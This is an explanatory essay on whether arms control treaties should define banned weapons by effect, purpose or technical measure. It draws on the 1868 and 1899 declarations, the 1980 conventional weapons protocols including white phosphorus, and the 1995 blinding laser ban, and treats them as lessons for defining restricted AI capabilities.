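# Defining prohibited capabilities by effect or by technology: arms control cases and AI

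## Three ways to define a forbidden weapon

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they develop, build, keep or use. Modern written agreements date from the 1860s. Some cap numbers, some forbid a whole class of weapon, and some govern only conduct in battle. Every agreement has to identify what it restricts. This has proved one of the harder parts of arms control, because the people who write a ban are usually worried about a harm, while soldiers, manufacturers and inspectors deal with objects. Legislators who want to forbid dangerous kinds of artificial intelligence now face the same difficulty, and some have turned to an old solution, a numerical limit, in their case on computing power.

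An effect-based definition identifies a forbidden weapon by the harm it causes or can cause. For example, the general rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering applies whatever the weapon is made of. A purpose-based definition identifies the weapon by what someone makes, holds or intends it for. States at the 1899 Hague peace conference, for instance, renounced projectiles whose object was to spread asphyxiating gas, but not ordinary shells that give off some foul gas when they burst. A technical definition relies on measurable properties such as weight, range, ingredients or computing power.

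Whether a rule seems to test effect or purpose can depend on its translation. The 1907 English version of the rule on unnecessary suffering forbade arms "calculated to" cause it, which sounds like a test of purpose. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions uses "of a nature to", which sounds like a test of effect. But the French phrases behind the two versions mean exactly the same thing, as Meyrowitz points out in *The Principle of Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering*.

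Technical definitions have a different weakness. The property they measure is nearly always a proxy for the harm the rule is meant to prevent. A speed limit, for example, is over-inclusive because it catches a careful driver speeding on an empty road, and under-inclusive because it misses a drunk driver who keeps to the limit. Drafters accept both kinds of error because a police officer can apply the rule with an instrument.

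### The 400-gramme limit of 1868

By the 1860s several European armies had rifle bullets that exploded when they hit something hard. They used them to blow up ammunition cases and to judge range. In 1867 Russia altered its version so that it also exploded in soft tissue, and Tsar Alexander II then called for an international rule. Trobec (2026), in *Old Laws, New Bullets*, describes how Prussia got the agenda widened to new weapons in general, with little result. Britain argued that regulating unknown future inventions would be unwise, and the Swedish delegation said that "one cannot prejudge the progress of science". The sixteen states at St Petersburg agreed on only one prohibition and a preamble.

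The *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* treats forbidden weapons by effect in its preamble and by technology in its operative clause. The preamble argues that the only legitimate object of war is to weaken the enemy's forces, that disabling men is enough for that, and that arms go too far if they "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men" or make their death inevitable. The operative clause omits this reasoning and commits the parties to renouncing, in wars among themselves, any projectile under 400 grammes that is explosive or carries a fulminating or inflammable charge. The substitution was deliberate, since the opening lines say that the commission had "fixed the technical limits" at which military necessity should give way to humanity.

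The 400-gramme limit was the weight of the smallest artillery shell of the day, according to *Exploding Bullets (Rule 78)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), a chapter of the Red Cross study of customary law (the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept). Trobec calls the limit arbitrary, and as a measure of suffering it certainly is, because nothing about a wound changes at 400 grammes. But it fitted the arsenals of 1868 rather well, because nobody yet had much use for explosive projectiles heavier than a rifle bullet and lighter than an artillery shell. An explosive rifle bullet could hit only one man, whom a plain bullet would have disabled anyway, whereas a shell could burst among many.

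Armies began using exploding anti-aircraft bullets in the First World War, followed by light grenades, explosive rounds for heavy machine guns and 20 mm cannon shells. On a plain reading, many of these break the declaration. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck report that the changes met no objection, and they restate the surviving rule, with no weight limit, as a ban on the anti-personnel use of bullets "which explode within the human body". State practice had replaced a technical definition with one based on effect and use.

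The new wording created a dispute, which the old wording had avoided, over what makes a bullet anti-personnel. A bullet might count because its makers designed it for use against people, because a soldier intends to use it that way, or because it actually explodes inside a body. Trobec agrees with the military lawyer William Boothby that only the design purpose counts. The British manual on the law of war likewise condemns explosive rounds designed solely for use against personnel, but permits half-inch and 20 mm explosive rounds against equipment even if they incidentally wound people. A US Army legal review quoted by the Case Matrix Network focused instead on the bullet's effect, and considered one that "will explode on impact with the human body" unlawful for use against personnel.

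The disagreement had practical consequences in 2010, when the US Army began field-testing the XM25, a shoulder weapon firing small explosive rounds that a soldier could program to burst at a chosen distance. Ruys, who examined the weapon against the customary rule, thinks that the rule now covers little more than explosive bullets meant for a single enemy, and that armies have long used, without protest, explosive rounds that do not need to strike a body, such as grenades. *The XM25 Individual Semi-automatic Airburst Weapon System* (2013) instead finds the weapon illegal, partly because of the projectile's weight and partly because some rounds could foreseeably explode inside people. Legal arguments therefore still rely partly on the 400-gramme limit, a century after armies stopped observing it as written.

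Meyrowitz takes the common view that the operative clause is out of date but the preamble has lost none of its value. The preamble was easier to keep, however, because it names no specific weapon, so a government can endorse it without giving up anything in its armoury. Its survival is therefore weak evidence that effect-based wording outlasts technical wording.

### Expanding bullets and the American amendment of 1899

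Soft lead bullets flatten when they hit a body and leave wide wounds. Sweden proposed in 1874 to treat them like explosive bullets, but the proposal failed because replacing them would have cost too much. Smokeless powder later drove bullets so hard that they needed a full metal jacket, and by the 1890s European armies had bullets that mostly kept their shape. Trobec argues that a prohibition became possible only then. But British troops in India complained that the jacketed bullet passed through a charging man without stopping him, and from 1895 the arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, made a version with a little of the lead core exposed at the tip.

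The Hague conference adopted a mixed definition of effect and construction. In the *Declaration on the Use of Bullets Which Expand or Flatten Easily*, the parties agree not to use bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body", such as those with a hard envelope that does not entirely cover the core or has incisions in it. The part about effect describes the change in the bullet but not the injury it causes.

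Two delegations objected to defining the banned bullet by its construction. The fullest account is in *The Peace Conference at the Hague* by Holls (1900), who belonged to the American delegation and takes its side. Sir John Ardagh, for Britain, complained that "technical details of construction" would make the ban too general and lead armies to disregard it. Captain William Crozier, for the United States, proposed defining the bullet by the wound instead. His text would have forbidden bullets that inflict "wounds of useless cruelty", such as explosive bullets, and every kind that did more than was needed to put a man out of the fight.

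Crozier's speech of 21 July, which warned of "danger in attempting to cover a principle by the specification of details", is still one of the best short statements of what goes wrong with technical definitions. He said that if armies moved to smaller calibres, their experts would want to restore the lost shock and would begin by reading the prohibitions. They could keep a full jacket but make most of it too thin to hold, shape the point so that the bullet tumbled inside the body, or give the bullet a form that tore flesh without changing shape. All of these designs would be lawful, and some would be crueller than a bullet that merely expanded in a regular way.

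Opponents answered that Crozier's wording was too vague and would leave little of the article intact. The committee kept its own text, twenty votes to two, with Portugal abstaining. In the full conference, Crozier asked for a vote on his amendment first. He lost that procedural vote seventeen to eight, and the conference never voted on the amendment itself. Holls, who thought the procedure absurd, concedes that the amendment would probably have failed anyway.

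Part of the warning proved correct. In 1914 the surgeon W. F. Stevenson described Germany's new pointed bullet as prone to tumble when it met slight resistance in the body, causing grievous injuries. The declaration did not cover this bullet. In *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, Coupland and Loye (2003) argue more generally that following the strict wording does not always achieve the treaty's aim of sparing people very large wounds.

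They also report that states have adhered widely to the declaration, which Crozier did not foresee, and that they knew of no proven violation in over a hundred years. His own text would probably not have matched that record, for a reason already visible at the conference. Britain had prepared a statement saying that its bullets had the minimum of destructive effect necessary and therefore could not inflict unnecessary suffering. Under a definition by useless cruelty, that argument is a complete defence, and it is made by the government that chose the bullet. Crozier insisted that his amendment did not permit the dum-dum "provided a case can be made out against it", but nobody had agreed on how to make out such a case.

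The ban's good record may reflect low demand for the weapon rather than good wording. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that arms control succeeds most often with weapons of no special military value. Most armies in 1899 were content with their jacketed bullets. The same conference could not agree to give up automatic rifles, which were easy to define but which many governments might want.

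The United States has kept its position since the vote. It never joined the declaration, and the Defense Department's Law of War Manual treats expanding bullets as unlawful only if they are calculated to cause superfluous injury. By contrast, *Expanding Bullets (Rule 77)*, from the Red Cross study, keeps the declaration's words about expanding and flattening but drops its examples of construction.

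### Four questions for any wording

Under the 400-gramme rule, an inspector can judge compliance before harm occurs by weighing the projectile and checking its filling. Under Crozier's rule, he needs wounds or an experiment that stands in for them, and the conference had just seen such an experiment disputed. Much of the case against the dum-dum came from tests by a Professor Bruns at Tübingen, which used bullets with a lead point extending about one diameter beyond the jacket. Ardagh called the resulting wounds "frightful" but said that the dum-dum was a quite different bullet.

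Neither declaration set up a judge or an inspectorate, so each government decided for itself whether its ammunition complied. A technical definition leaves less room for self-serving judgement later, but states pursue their own interests earlier, when they choose the number. *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* (Ford, 2021) describes the League of Nations talks of 1926–27, where delegates argued over whether to measure air power by total engine horsepower, by the load the aircraft could lift or by the number of personnel. Countries tended to support the measure that favoured them.

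The wording of a ban can miss weapons it was meant to cover and catch others by mistake. The 1899 gas declaration covered projectiles, but Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915, which Lamberth and Scharre note made the attack technically permissible. Misses are usually more embarrassing, but catching too much also does damage, because armies that find a rule unworkable stop following even the sensible part of it.

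The closing clause of the 1868 declaration reserves a right to reach a new understanding whenever someone draws up "a precise proposition" in view of future improvements in weapons. It sets no procedure or deadline for negotiations, and the expanding-bullet ban took another thirty-one years. Meanwhile, governments could change the declaration more quickly in practice by fielding new weapons and seeing whether anyone complained.

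### Bans on use and bans on possession

Both declarations are use bans. They forbid parties to use the weapon in war with each other but do not limit making or storing it. A possession ban also forbids developing, producing or keeping the weapon. Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) describes the whole range, from treaties that block access to the underlying technology, to bans on development and stockpiling, to caps on numbers, and finally to rules for the battlefield.

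A definition that works for a ban on use can fail for a ban on possession. Police forces around the world carry expanding bullets, in part because a bullet that stays in its target is less likely to hit a bystander. A ban on using these bullets can leave police out by applying only in war, but a ban on possession with the same definition would outlaw police stocks. A stored weapon also has not hurt anyone yet, so applying an effect-based definition means predicting what the weapon would do, and applying a purpose-based one means inferring its purpose from quantities, packaging and plans.

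Drafters favor measurable features because inspectors can check them, and will sometimes ban much more than they need to in order to use them. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones might ban all small armed drones, whatever their software, because nobody can tell from the outside what software a drone is running.

Dual use, where the same thing has peaceful and harmful applications, is a reason to define a weapon by its purpose. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but not its possession, so it never had to specify which chemicals a factory could keep. The later conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) do ban possession, and both define what is banned mainly by purpose. Under what lawyers call the general purpose criterion, every agent is banned unless its holder has it for a permitted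 purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine, for example, killed men at Ypres and also disinfects drinking water, and no chemical test can distinguish the two supplies. People often describe both conventions as technical bans, no doubt because the chemical convention has schedules, long annexed lists of named substances, but that description is wrong about the core of both treaties.

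## Undetectable fragments and incendiary weapons: two protocols of 1980

States took a different approach to conventional weapons, those that are not nuclear, chemical or biological. American use of napalm in Vietnam had caused wide public anger. After six years of expert meetings and negotiations, a United Nations conference in Geneva adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on 10 October 1980. The convention is a framework for separate protocols, each covering one kind of weapon or hazard. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross factsheet *1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2021), it applies two general customary rules to specific weapons. Those rules, against unnecessary suffering and against indiscriminate weapons, concern effects, so the negotiators had to translate a kind of harm into a description of a weapon.

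Protocol I bans the use of weapons whose "primary effect" is to injure people with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. Protocol III restricts the use of weapons "primarily designed" to set fires or burn people. The first test is based on effect and the second on purpose, though the wording is similar. Neither protocol limits possession or provides for inspectors. Protocol I has caused almost no argument, but states have argued about the definition in Protocol III every year since 2010.

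### A ban in one sentence

Protocol I has a single operative sentence, which prohibits any weapon "the primary effect of which is to injure" by fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the human body. Metal shows up on an X-ray because it absorbs far more radiation than flesh does, while plastic and wood absorb about as much as the flesh around them. The Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance* explains that doctors struggle to remove fragments they cannot locate. The victim is already out of the fight by then, so this difficulty only adds the useless suffering that the St Petersburg preamble condemned.

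Many governments had wanted to prohibit much more. Mathews (2001), in *The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, describes a split between neutral European and developing states, which thought high-technology anti-personnel weapons especially inhumane, and the major military powers, which resisted prohibitions or wanted to negotiate them elsewhere. Mexico proposed to ban cluster warheads and other devices that throw out large numbers of small fragments or pellets, whatever they were made of. The United Nations (1979) report on the preparatory talks includes this draft and records that the delegates discussed fragmentation weapons only briefly and ran out of time.

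Thirty-two states, including the United States, sponsored the narrow proposal on undetectable fragments in 1978, and the Soviet Union and seven other socialist states then joined them. The working group agreed on it unanimously, but forwarded its landmine text with many square brackets around disputed wording.

The word "primary" kept the ban from covering too many weapons. Munitions contain plastic in their casings, fuzes and packing, and when they explode, some of it ends up in people. A ban on every weapon that leaves undetectable fragments would have outlawed a good part of every arsenal. As written, the rule does not cover a steel grenade with a plastic fuze, because the steel does most of the wounding. It also seems not to cover a plastic-cased landmine, which injures mainly by blast, although a surgeon may have just as much trouble finding the plastic in the victim. The definition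 is therefore under-inclusive if judged by the harm alone, but armies could accept it without redesigning their weapons.

The protocol does not explain how to decide which effect is primary. One could count fragments, wounds, or deaths, and the answers might differ for a shell filled with steel and glass. The question has not mattered in practice. The closest historical example is probably the glass-bodied mine that Germany laid late in the Second World War, but its makers chose glass to save metal and to defeat mine detectors.

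Even careful summaries can turn the effect test into a purpose test. The Arms Control Association describes Protocol I as a ban on weapons "designed to wound or kill" with undetectable fragments. Both the protocol and this summary cover a shell deliberately filled with plastic pellets. But if a manufacturer adopted a plastic casing to save weight, and the weapon turned out to wound mainly through bits of the casing, the protocol would forbid its use, while a ban worded like the summary would allow it.

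### X-rays and eight grammes of iron

Protocol I defines undetectable fragments by reference to X-rays but does not specify the type of machine, the size of fragment or the depth of tissue. A modern CT scanner also uses X-rays and can find objects that a flat film misses, so the class of undetectable fragments has probably shrunk since 1980 without any amendment to the treaty. This change is fairly harmless, since a fragment that doctors can find is also less cruel. Still, the X-ray test does not always match what doctors can find. A splinter that shows up only on ultrasound counts as undetectable under the treaty, while a steel splinter counts as detectable even in a field hospital with no X-ray machine.

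Plastic mines raised a different detection problem. Mathews notes that greater use of plastic and more compact designs had made mines cheaper, and harder for deminers and farmers to find. In 1996 states amended the convention's mines protocol to ban undetectable anti-personnel mines, and this time they specified what counts as detectable. The technical annex requires a mine to give commonly available detectors a signal equivalent to that of at least eight grammes of iron in a single mass. Manufacturers must build the necessary material or device into mines made after 1 January 1997. Soldiers may attach it to older mines before laying them, provided it is not easily removable.

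A manufacturer can use any material that produces a signal equivalent to that of the iron an inspector uses as a reference. Anyone with a detector and a lump of iron can check a mine before it is used. Inspecting an unused weapon does not reveal its "primary effect", just as it would not reveal the cruelty referred to in Crozier's text of 1899.

Such different drafting makes sense once one looks at what each rule asked armies to do. The 1996 protocol told them how to build a weapon that many of them meant to keep using, and a factory cannot work from the word "detectable". Protocol I only had to describe a weapon that nobody planned to make. The 1996 annex also let states put off the rule for older mines by up to nine years. Delay clauses of this kind usually mean that compliance will cost somebody something, and Protocol I has none. (A separate treaty in 1997 banned anti-personnel mines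 altogether for the states that joined it.)

### "Primarily designed" to burn

Protocol III covers munitions primarily designed to set fire to objects or burn people, through flame or heat from a chemical reaction on the target. It excludes munitions with "incidental incendiary effects", such as illuminants, tracers, smoke and signalling systems, and certain munitions that combine fire with blast, penetration or fragmentation. The protocol forbids attacking civilians with incendiary weapons and dropping them from aircraft on military targets within a concentration of civilians. The rule for ground-launched weapons is looser, and soldiers in the open get no specific protection.

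Thirteen states, among them Sweden, Egypt and Mexico, proposed a complete ban on the use of incendiary weapons, and their draft already contained both the words "primarily designed" and the exception for smoke. Jamaica and Mexico objected to another exception, for combined munitions aimed at aircraft and armoured vehicles, because they wanted the prohibition to be total, but they did not object to the one for smoke. When a drafting group merged the proposals in 1979, it put square brackets around the complete ban but not around the exclusion of smoke. The drafts of 1978 and 1979 therefore do not support the view that the military powers inserted the smoke exception to protect their own stocks.

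The negotiators had heard evidence about white phosphorus, the chemical most likely to cause trouble. At the expert meetings of the mid-1970s, burn specialists testified that napalm and white phosphorus burns were generally deeper and more painful than others. *Uncontrolled Burn*, a September 2026 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, recounts this testimony and adds that some states voiced concern about leaving white phosphorus out. But the public had been angry about napalm, and a definition based on what a weapon is designed to do fits napalm very well, since armies make it to burn things. The exception let armies keep their flares, tracers and smoke shells, so the wording, like the 400-gramme limit, suited the arsenals of its day.

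### White phosphorus

White phosphorus catches fire on contact with oxygen, burns at around 815°C and gives off a dense white smoke for about seven minutes. Armies use it to hide troops, light up or mark targets, and set fire to fuel and ammunition. They also use it to drive people out of buildings and trenches so that gunfire or high explosive can kill them outside. A shell that bursts in the air scatters burning felt wedges soaked in the chemical over an area 125 to 250 metres across.

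Phosphorus burns can reach the bone. Particles left in a wound can reignite when a nurse removes the bandage, and phosphorus that enters the bloodstream can cause several organs to fail. In 2009 an eight-year-old Afghan girl named Razia arrived at the American hospital at Bagram. The staff did not know that she still had phosphorus in her face and throat, and when they put an oxygen mask on her, the phosphorus caught fire and melted the mask. She needed more than fifteen operations over the next three months.

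A white phosphorus shell meets part of Protocol III's definition of an incendiary weapon, because it delivers a substance that burns by chemical reaction. But the definition also depends on the purpose the munition was designed for, so it does not cover a shell designed to produce smoke, and the protocol lists smoke systems among its exceptions. The gunner's intent is irrelevant to the definition. Norwegian People's Aid's *Incendiary Weapons*, citing Human Rights Watch, reports that the United States and some other governments consider these munitions to be outside the protocol even when soldiers use them deliberately for their incendiary effect. This reading has an unattractive result but is fair to the text, since "designed" most naturally refers to the purpose for which the munition was made.

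A different purpose test would be based on the aim of the attack. It would cover a smoke shell fired to burn people in a trench, but it would still not cover one fired to hide troops, even if the shell set a village alight. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not fill the gap either, because it deals with poisoning, and armies use white phosphorus for its ability to burn.

Human Rights Watch lists reported uses of white phosphorus since 2000 by the United States in Iraq (2004), NATO and anti-government forces in Afghanistan (2005–2011), Ethiopia in Somalia (2007), the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen (2016) and the US-led coalition in Iraq and Syria (2017). Israel used it in Gaza in 2008–09 and again in 2023. In January 2009, white phosphorus shells burst over the Gaza City headquarters of the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, injuring three people and burning warehouses that held $3.7 million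 in medical supplies.

The most detailed evidence comes from southern Lebanon. Ahmad Baydoun, a researcher at the Delft University of Technology, has used videos and photographs to record 286 bursts of individual white phosphorus munitions there between October 2023 and May 2026. For March to May 2026, he found 22 incidents involving 33 munitions. Human Rights Watch has not independently checked his full count for 2023 and 2024, but it verified Israeli use of white phosphorus in at least 17 municipalities between October 2023 and June 2024. In five of them, it documented phosphorus landing on the roofs of homes. It also confirmed that Israeli artillery fired at least two white phosphorus shells over homes in the town of Yohmor on 3 March 2026.

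### Should the definition follow the burn?

Human Rights Watch argues that the law should define incendiary weapons by the burns they cause, because people suffer the same burns whatever the weapon was designed to do. Panama made this proposal most directly, saying in 2021 that the definition should focus on weapons' effects on people "regardless of their purpose". At least ten states have called in the past five years for amending the law to close the protocol's gaps, and at least 27 have asked for dedicated discussions. Beyond a new definition, Human Rights Watch would like a complete ban on producing, transferring, stockpiling and using incendiary weapons and weapons with incendiary effects.

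Borrowing the wording of Protocol I, to restrict weapons whose primary effect is to burn, would probably not cover white phosphorus reliably. A smoke shell produces mostly smoke, so a government could argue with some justification that burning is a secondary effect. To close that gap, the drafters would have to drop "primary" as well as "designed", but the definition would then also cover tracers, flares and any bomb that starts a fire. They would need a new list of exceptions, and states would argue over each item on it.

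Narrower options would single out white phosphorus. In 2009, a UN fact-finding mission on the Gaza conflict recommended that states seriously consider banning its use as a smokescreen. Some firms that screen investments already list white phosphorus weapons by name, alongside incendiary weapons. Naming the chemical is a technical definition, and a rather good one for this purpose, because an inspector can identify what a shell contains without knowing why anyone made it. However, the definition would not cover a new smoke chemical that also burns people.

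States that oppose reopening the protocol have mostly relied on procedure. The convention's meetings work by consensus, which in practice gives each state a veto. Protocol III had its own agenda item in 2017 and 2018, but Russia then blocked its renewal. In 2021 Ireland asked only for informal consultations, and that also failed, largely because of Russia. Russia has usually argued in Geneva that the protocol needs better compliance rather than new text. Mathews reached a similar view of the whole convention in 2001, blaming its poor results on lack of respect for the rules rather than on the provisions themselves.

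The compliance argument is weak for white phosphorus. A state that fires white phosphorus smoke shells over a village may be complying fully with Protocol III, because on the usual reading the protocol does not cover such shells. The argument is stronger if it refers to the general law of war, which forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. Human Rights Watch itself holds that bursting white phosphorus over populated areas is already unlawful on this ground.

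HonestReporting, a group that criticises media coverage of Israel, quotes Brian Cox, a retired US Army officer who teaches law at Cornell, as saying that this conclusion is wrong and that journalists misclassify white phosphorus as an incendiary weapon under Protocol III. Cox and Human Rights Watch largely agree on the classification but disagree about whether the general rule makes these attacks unlawful. The best reason for wanting a specific rule seems to be that it could settle this question without an argument over each attack.

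Change through the convention looks unlikely for now. Human Rights Watch had urged states to agree at the November 2026 review conference to set aside time for Protocol III. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and that states spent the final days weakening a text about autonomous weapons until Russia would accept it. Human Rights Watch now wants supporters to take the subject to the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote, or hold their own talks. A treaty negotiated that way might have better wording, but the states that use white phosphorus could refuse to join it.

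### Why Protocol I has a clean record

No well-documented breach of Protocol I is known. This is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems, because the convention has no monitoring system, and Mathews judged in 2001 that the extent of adherence to Protocols I and III was unclear. Still, photographs and hospital reports have repeatedly revealed the use of white phosphorus without any official monitor. If an army had been filling shells with plastic or glass on a large scale, surgeons would probably have noticed.

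Protocol I had 120 parties in July 2024, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, and Protocol III had 117 in August 2026, so membership cannot explain the difference between the two protocols. Enforcement cannot explain it either, because both lack it. Their wording differs, but so does the usefulness of the weapons they cover. Plastic and glass are lighter than steel, so fragments of them lose speed sooner and generally penetrate less, and making fragments hard for surgeons to find does not help win battles. White phosphorus is useful to armies because it quickly produces a thick smokescreen.

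A third proposal from the same negotiations helps to separate the effect of good wording from that of low demand for a weapon. Mexico and Sweden wanted to restrict small-calibre bullets that tumble or break up soon after entering the body, much as Captain Crozier had foreseen in 1899. Their 1979 draft was far more exact than Protocol I. Testers would fire each bullet from 50 to 100 metres away into a material that behaves like muscle, and measure how much energy the bullet lost per millimetre over the first 70 and the first 140 millimetres. The draft called the two energy limits Y and Z and left their values for later negotiation.

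The sponsors did not need armies to give up small calibres, since research had shown that some of the new bullets stayed stable after impact and that better design could reduce tumbling in others. But several countries had begun producing lighter rifles, which let a soldier carry more ammunition, and the 1980 convention contained nothing on bullets. Protocol I passed unanimously, although it was a single sentence that left "primary" undefined and the bullet test that failed was the most carefully specified. Low demand for the weapons it banned must therefore explain most of Protocol I's success.

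The drafting also deserves some credit for the rule's survival since 1980. Armies went on using weapons with plastic parts, and they would by now have disregarded a ban on every undetectable fragment, as they did the 400-gramme limit. The word "primary" has allowed them to use such weapons without weakening the rule. How well the wording would restrain an army that really wanted undetectable fragments is unknown, since none seems to have wanted them.

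## Blinding laser weapons

Blinding lasers were a harder test of treaty wording because several armies were paying to develop them when states agreed on a ban. A review conference in Vienna adopted the ban as Protocol IV of the same convention on 13 October 1995. It forbids parties to use or transfer laser weapons designed to blind people permanently.

Armies have used lasers since the mid-1960s to measure the distance to a target, and later to guide bombs and missiles. These lasers can accidentally damage sight because the eye focuses the beam into a tiny spot on the retina. *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988), a US Army legal opinion that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) later published, states that this multiplies the energy per unit of area by 100,000. Binoculars make the injury worse by collecting more light.

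Negotiators could hardly write a technical definition of blinding laser weapons, because laser tools are so similar to them. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) reports that light of roughly 400 to 1,400 nanometres passes easily to the retina. Both the rangefinder on the American M1 tank (1,064 nanometres) and a portable laser weapon called Dazer (755 nanometres) operate in that range. The energy that destroys an electronic sensor is also close to the energy that damages an eye. A limit strict enough to ban the weapon would probably have banned the rangefinder too. Doswald-Beck (1996), then deputy head of the ICRC's legal division, reports in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that nobody at the Vienna negotiations proposed one.

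### The wording of Article 1

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision. The ban applies whether blinding is a weapon's only combat function or one of several.

The words "laser weapons" confine the ban to one technology. An army that blinded people with an intense ordinary lamp would not breach Article 1. The wording also excludes lasers that are not weapons, though the protocol does not say how to tell the difference. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) distinguishes them by function. A rangefinder helps another weapon hit its target, while a laser weapon does the harm with its own beam, even if the two devices have much the same specifications.

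The phrase "specifically designed" makes the ban depend on a weapon's purpose, and the delegations disagreed about what it meant. France took "specifically" to mean exclusively, and Britain would have preferred "primarily". The United States said the word also covered a laser for which blinding was only one function. The ICRC's delegate objected that a ban should not depend on an ambiguous word that would be hard to translate. The conference wrote the American meaning into the text.

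This addition matters because most blinding lasers also had another function. The US Army's Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which fitted onto an M16 rifle, was officially meant to find and disrupt enemy optics. The Army also said that the device could burn out a human retina at 3,000 feet. Human Rights Watch quotes a 1994 Army legal opinion that a ban on weapons meant solely to blind would not affect the LCMS, since its "primary effect" was on optical devices and its effect on people was only "ancillary". The "primary effect" test of Protocol I would have given the Army the same defence. Under the final wording of Article 1, a second function does not exempt a weapon from the ban.

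Applying the protocol requires evidence of what a weapon's designers intended. In 1995, a sales leaflet from the Chinese company Norinco provided clear evidence by listing injury to the eyes of enemy combatants among the major applications of its portable "laser disturber". A manufacturer that knows the protocol can omit such a statement, which makes intent harder to show.

The protocol defines permanent blindness as irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision that is seriously disabling, with no prospect of recovery. It sets the threshold at visual acuity below 20/200 on the Snellen scale, measured using both eyes. A person at 20/200 has to stand 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight can see from 200 feet. The United States had proposed 20/400, which would have left out more injuries.

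The Snellen threshold is poorly suited to laser injuries. Snellen charts measure blur, and the World Health Organization's thresholds largely reflect its work on cataracts, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. The threshold does not account for lost peripheral vision. Because the test uses both eyes, the threshold also seems to exclude a person who is completely blind in one eye but sees well with the other. John Marshall, a specialist whom the ICRC brought to Vienna, advised delegates to describe the disability and drop the figure. A few delegations insisted on keeping it so that they could establish violations, and one said that its weapons designers needed it.

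"Unenhanced vision" means the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. The United States wanted the phrase to exclude lasers that attack optical systems from the ban. Read literally, Article 1 therefore does not cover a weapon designed only to blind soldiers who are looking through binoculars or a gunsight.

### A narrow ban and a broad duty

Article 2 is much broader than Article 1. It requires parties using any laser system to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, including training their forces. Some delegates mentioned eye-safe rangefinders as a suitable measure. Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use, including use against optical equipment.

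Doswald-Beck and Peters both deny that Article 3 permits attacks on people holding binoculars. The beam passes through the binoculars without damaging them and reaches the eye, so the blinding is the direct result of the attack. But if the target is a camera with a screen behind it, the beam never reaches the operator, and anyone it blinds is probably a bystander. Although this is a good reading of Article 3, a government could still answer that a weapon built only to work through optics falls outside Article 1 and so needs no exemption.

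The protocol bans a weapon outright only if it uses a named technology, lasers, and is designed to cause a particular effect, permanent blindness, though people often describe it as a ban on an effect. Article 2 covers every military laser, whatever its design purpose, but only requires states to do what is feasible to avoid causing permanent blindness. The ICRC casebook, by contrast, implies that the protocol bans only a technology when it asks students whether agreements like this one should forbid the effect on people and "not merely a weapon's technology".

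### How the negotiators gave up a ban on blinding

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973. In 1986 it joined Switzerland in asking an international Red Cross conference to declare the anti-personnel use of lasers illegal, but a few interested governments objected and most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction.

The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. Participants examined whether anyone was likely to make such weapons in large numbers and what the beams did to the eye. They also compared blindness with other war wounds, because opponents of regulation argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. At the last meeting, officials from 22 countries disagreed about whether existing law already forbade blinding by laser, but most participants favoured a specific treaty rule.

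In its 1988 opinion, the Army made the best case against a ban on blinding lasers. It argued that lasers were more humane than shell fragments and mines, which had always blinded soldiers and often killed them too. It also argued that a ban would be inconsistent, because an enemy using a laser to measure the distance to a tank could lawfully blind the soldiers riding on it, but could not aim a laser at a soldier walking ten metres away.

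The inconsistency is not really a problem, since the law of war often forbids attacking people, typically civilians near a military target, whom an army may lawfully harm by accident. As for humanity, Peters notes that rifles and other conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they hit. About half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, but blinded soldiers never do. Human Rights Watch adds that an army would probably follow the laser with lethal fire, so a victim might be blinded and then killed.

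In August 1994 the ICRC proposed a rule whose first sentence defined the prohibition only by its effect: "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited". Several governments accepted a ban on blinding with lasers, but not one that named no weapon. The chairman's draft of January 1995 therefore contained two prohibitions. One, based on effect and use, covered laser beams "of a nature to cause permanent blindness" when directed against eyesight as a method of warfare. The other covered laser weapons "primarily designed to blind".

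Only the United States opposed having any protocol. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said that the difficulties for legitimate lasers would outweigh "any arguable humanitarian benefits to be gained" (Arkin, 1995, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*).

American policy changed within eight months. Norinco showed its laser at an arms fair that spring, which suggested that other armies would soon be able to buy one. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American programmes, and on 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry. On 1 September the Pentagon announced that it prohibited "the use of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision". Article 1 repeats this wording almost exactly, but adds phrases about combat functions and corrective lenses.

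The Pentagon had signed a $16.8 million production contract for the LCMS the day before. It covered 50 weapons and 25 low-power training units, with about 2,500 weapons planned. Human Rights Watch suspected that the new policy's wording, particularly the phrase "unenhanced vision", would allow every existing programme to continue.

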